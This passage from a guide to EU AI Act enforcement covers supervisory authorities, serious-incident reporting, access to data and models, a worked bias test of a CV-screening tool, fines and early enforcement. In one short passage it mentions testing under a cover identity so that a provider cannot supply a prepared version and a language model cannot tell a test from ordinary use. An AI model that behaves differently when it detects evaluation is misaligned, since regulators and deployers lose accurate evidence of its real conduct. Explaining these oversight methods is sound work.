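5. Label every draft as a draft, and never claim a presumption of conformity from one. Replace old references to prEN 18229-2 as a standard on robustness.
6. Keep the test data, the settings and a working copy of the test environment, so that an outsider can repeat the tests. State how much the results vary between runs.
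7. List what nobody has tested yet, why the system is acceptable without it and when the tests will follow.
8. Collect the documentation for any bought-in model before the launch, and record which questions the supplier did not answer.
9. Ask someone who did not build the system to go through the steps of Annex VI and try to reject the file. Keep their objections and the answers.
10. Sign the EU declaration of conformity only when the file is complete, and put a copy in the file, as point 8 of Annex IV requires.
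11. Check the Official Journal every three months. When a standard on accuracy or robustness appears, compare it with the file line by line. Following it remains voluntary, but an authority will want to know why the provider's own method is as good.

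## Who checks compliance and what they can do

The CV company can put its tool on sale before any outsider has read its technical file. After the launch, a market surveillance authority can demand the file, test the tool and order the company to change or withdraw it.

### Which authority is responsible

National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Notified bodies do most of their work before the launch, and only on systems that need an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Article 74* page and the amended Article 75 divide the work like this:

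| System or model | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Section A products, such as the X-ray classifier | The authority that already supervises the product, unless the state picks another |
| Credit models and other high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions market or use for their services | The financial supervisor, unless the state picks another |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes | The data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
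| Other Annex III systems, such as the CV tool | An authority that the state designates |
| Systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Systems of the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The original Act let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems and extended its role to systems and models developed by different companies in the same group, and to the large platforms. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even if one company developed both the system and the model. They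 also still supervise systems provided by financial institutions, police forces and border authorities.

A national authority supervises the CV tool because its maker bought the language model from another firm. If the model's developer sold a rival CV tool, only the AI Office would supervise that developer. National authorities would still supervise retailers using the rival tool, so one faulty ranking could involve two supervisors. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

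The European Union's amendment also lets AI Office staff enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms when investigating these systems. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the office can make binding instead of continuing the case.

The cap on periodic penalties, which are meant to make a company obey an order, is unclear. It is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for each day. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €137,000, while 5% of annual turnover is €50 million, which would use up a year's revenue in 20 days. Since the penalties must be proportionate, the lower figure is surely the right one.

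### How many states have named their authorities

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves notified bodies. Another twelve had appointed one of the two, announced a choice or drafted a law, and six had appointed neither. An undated list on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page gives contact points for eight states, but three still await a final national decision.

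By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes every state as having complied. The two counts may measure different things, because a state can notify the Commission of the many bodies that already inspect toys, lifts and medical devices before its parliament has given them powers under the AI Act. *Single Point of Contact*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, refers to contact points in all 27 states, so some states have probably also caught up since June.

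States have also organised compliance checks differently. Cyprus has one authority for everything, while Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies. CMS warns that this decentralised approach may fragment the rules, and the risk is greatest for vague duties like those in Article 15, which two authorities could easily interpret differently.

### When a CV tool starts to penalise career breaks

Suppose the CV company switches to a new version of the language model in spring 2029 without repeating all its tests. The tool starts giving lower scores to people who have taken a year off work, many of whom are mothers. After two months, a retailer notices that it is inviting far fewer women to interviews.

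The company first has to decide whether this is a "serious incident". A fall in accuracy alone does not count. Under Article 3(49), the system must directly or indirectly cause one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

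The third point fits, because EU law prohibits indirect sex discrimination in recruitment. However, an employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages women, so a court may have to decide whether anyone broke the law. Article 73 requires a report once a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, but it does not specify how sure the company must be that there was a breach. The company should report early, since Article 73 allows it to send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

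The report goes to the authority of the state where the incident happened. The company must send it as soon as it has established the likely link, and these are the latest dates:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A discriminatory tool could fall under the two-day limit if it harms applicants in several member states. The reporting period may also start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a retailer that waits a week to tell the company could use up nearly half of the company's 15 days. The company should require its customers by contract to report such problems immediately.

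For medical devices such as the X-ray classifier, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If the classifier misses a pneumonia and the patient dies, the vendor reports the death under medical device law instead.

After reporting, the CV company must investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. It should go back to the old language model at once, as long as it keeps a working copy of the faulty version. Keeping a copy may be impossible if the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer has already replaced it. The company should at least have saved the inputs, the scores and the version numbers.

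The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Those bodies can then ask the authority for the company's documentation.

### Documents, data and source code

Article 74(12) gives the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, where relevant to its task. It can access them remotely, for example through an API. In the CV case, it would start with the test reports for the old and new language models. If the company never tested CVs with career breaks, the authority already has a good reason to doubt its risk management.

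Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for its request and can get the code only if it needs it to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. This restriction matters little in robustness cases, because the cause of a problem usually lies in the data or the trained model. Few people could find a bias against career breaks, for example, by reading the program.

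Access to the trained model is a more serious gap. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between auditors who can only send inputs and observe outputs ("black-box" access) and those who can also inspect a model's parameters ("white-box" access). Point 4.5 of Annex VII lets a notified body inspect the model and its parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 mentions neither. A provider could therefore argue that market surveillance authorities have no right to inspect them.

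The argument is weak, because Article 74 leaves intact the authorities' powers under the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Under that regulation, they can demand technical information and access to embedded software where necessary to assess compliance. It would also be odd if a private notified body could see more than the public authority that checks its work. But the authority should expect a provider to insist on the same conditions as for source code.

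The CV company can't hand over the language model's parameters or training data, because it doesn't have them. Under Article 75(3), if the national authority can't finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information from the developer.

### Testing the tool

The authority could use 400 real CVs and make two versions of each, identical except for a one-year career break. It would run them through the tool and count how often the break changes whether the applicant makes the shortlist. With invented figures, the result might be:

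| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions on the shortlist, or neither | 328 |
| Only the version without a break | 60 |
| Only the version with a break | 12 |

If the tool were merely inconsistent, about half of the 72 changes would go in each direction, and the chance of a split as uneven as 60 to 12 would be less than 1 in 100 million. The authority can therefore conclude that the tool penalises career breaks. To show that the new language model caused this, it would need a similar test of the old version.

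The authority also has to make sure it tests the product customers use. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74(5) lets them use this power remotely. An official could subscribe to the CV tool as an ordinary small employer and mix the altered CVs with genuine ones. This makes it harder for a provider to supply a specially prepared version, and for a language model to distinguish the test from ordinary use.

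### From the order to a ban

If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the tool presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the tool complies with all obligations under the Act. If the tool does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also takes copies already in use out of service. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if product law sets a shorter limit.

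That is very little time to retrain a system, test it and possibly repeat the conformity assessment. The CV company could probably meet the deadline only by returning to the earlier version or switching off the scoring. A provider is in a much better position if it keeps its last compliant version ready to reinstall.

The company has to correct every affected copy in the EU, including those outside the country that investigated. If it does nothing, the authority can ban or withdraw the tool and must notify the Commission and the other states, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must take similar steps, but if one does, the Commission decides.

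Article 82 covers systems that meet all the requirements but are still dangerous. The authority can order measures against the risk without proving a breach of Article 15. For Section A products, the product law's procedures replace those in Articles 79 to 83 if they protect people equally well.

### How high the fines can be

Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their systems comply with Article 15. Under Article 99(4), providers that breach this obligation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. In 2026, the European Union extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

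| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CV company | €6 million | €180,000 | €180,000 |
| A small mid-cap | €150 million | €4.5 million | €4.5 million |
| A company just too large to be a small mid-cap | €160 million | €4.8 million | €15 million |
| A large technology company | €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The maximum fine more than triples when a company outgrows the small mid-cap limits. A fine may be far lower than the maximum, because authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was negligent, what the company did to limit the harm and whether it reported the problem itself. Member states can also provide for warnings. Fines for giving an authority incorrect or misleading answers have a separate limit of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again with the lower figure for smaller companies.

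Failure to report a serious incident is less clearly covered. Article 99(4) does not list the reporting duty in Article 73, so the fine depends on national law unless the authority can show that the provider's quality management system lacked a reporting procedure. The amendment, however, lets the AI Office impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% for a breach of any applicable provision. A model developer that hides an incident with its own CV tool could therefore face a higher fine than an independent company that does the same.

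None of this money goes to the rejected applicants. They can complain to the authority, but they have to sue under discrimination law or other national rules to get compensation.

### Who can repeat a robustness test?

The CV test takes few resources, but to check the X-ray classifier, an authority needs several hundred recent images that the vendor has never seen, radiologists to label them, and experts who understand both the software and the machines. Member states must give their authorities adequate staff, money and infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, but no minimum budget is set.

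Shared laboratories would help authorities test AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 84* page, the Commission must designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". Under the general rules on market surveillance, such facilities test products for authorities and develop new methods. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any for AI. One laboratory could keep a secret set of test X-rays for all 27 member states, which would cost less than 27 separate collections and make it harder for vendors to train their systems on the test images.

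Authorities' limited capacity matters more because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Suppose a country has 600 such systems and its authority can thoroughly examine 12 a year. If it chose at random, it would reach each system about once in 50 years. The authority therefore has to rely on complaints and incident reports, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software caused the rejection.

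### What auditors think an audit needs

Authorities also lack an agreed procedure for auditing robustness. In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what such a procedure should include. They derived 43 requirements from a search of 2,890 publications; the list appeared earlier as a checklist for test reports. In July and August 2026, they invited 1,720 people found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the requirements from 1 to 5, and 143 replied.

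The respondents supported all 43 requirements. For 41 of them, at least 75% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The requirements include independent auditors, a clear policy on what auditors may access, and repeated assessments when the model, the data or the conditions change. Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover dependence on other companies' models and services, so the researchers added a 44th requirement. It asks auditors to state how limited access to such components restricts their conclusions, which is the problem with the CV tool.

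Such broad approval is weak evidence that all the requirements are necessary. The respondents rated each one separately, without having to choose between them or pay for them. Only 8% of those invited replied, and they may care more about robustness than most. The researchers looked for people with experience of AI or related assessments, not for market surveillance officials, so the results provide little information about what a public authority could afford. An authority with two technical experts would need to know which requirements to check first, and the study does not rank them for that purpose.

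### Enforcing a duty without a number

Article 15 sets no minimum figure that an authority could use to show that a system falls short, so a provider could answer any bad test result by arguing that the system's robustness is still "appropriate".

Defenders of the Act can reply that EU product-safety law has long combined general requirements with checks after products go on sale. The Future of Life Institute calls market surveillance a well-established concept in EU law. Authorities have withdrawn unsafe toys and appliances for decades, even though the legislation does not set a numerical limit for every possible danger.

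The reply is convincing about the legal method, but AI products are harder to check than toys. A laboratory can pull on a teddy bear's eye to see whether it comes off, and the next bear from the same factory will be much the same. A CV-screening tool can change overnight, and its faults may appear only across hundreds of applicants. Toy inspectors also have detailed standards to work from, while the standard on AI robustness is unfinished.

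Authorities can avoid part of the problem by holding providers to the accuracy they declare. Suppose the X-ray vendor declares an accuracy of 95%, and the authority finds that the classifier correctly classifies only 176 of 200 suitable images, or 88%. If the declared figure were true, a result this poor would occur less than once in 5,000 such tests. The authority can then challenge the declaration without deciding what accuracy is appropriate.

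The authority can also rely on the provider's duty to demonstrate compliance when asked. A vendor that never tested its classifier on portable machines can't show that the classifier is robust enough for a ward that uses them. An authority therefore doesn't have to accept the conclusion of a provider's self-assessment. These methods work less well against a provider that sets itself low targets, documents them carefully and meets them. The authority would then have to show that the targets are too low, and it has little to compare them with.

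### First enforcement steps

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before then, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

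On 1 September, the Commission reportedly sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright. The claim comes from *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, and lacks official confirmation. Even if it is accurate, an information request is an early step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. A dispute about security could still become the first test of what "adequate" cybersecurity means in Article 55.

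Article 15 does not apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet have fined a company for breaching it. If a national authority acts in 2028 and the company appeals, the national court can ask the Court of Justice what "as resilient as possible" means. The Court usually takes more than a year to answer such questions, so a ruling before 2030 would be quick. Appeals against AI Office decisions go directly to the EU courts, so the first ruling might come from a dispute over a model developer's own product.
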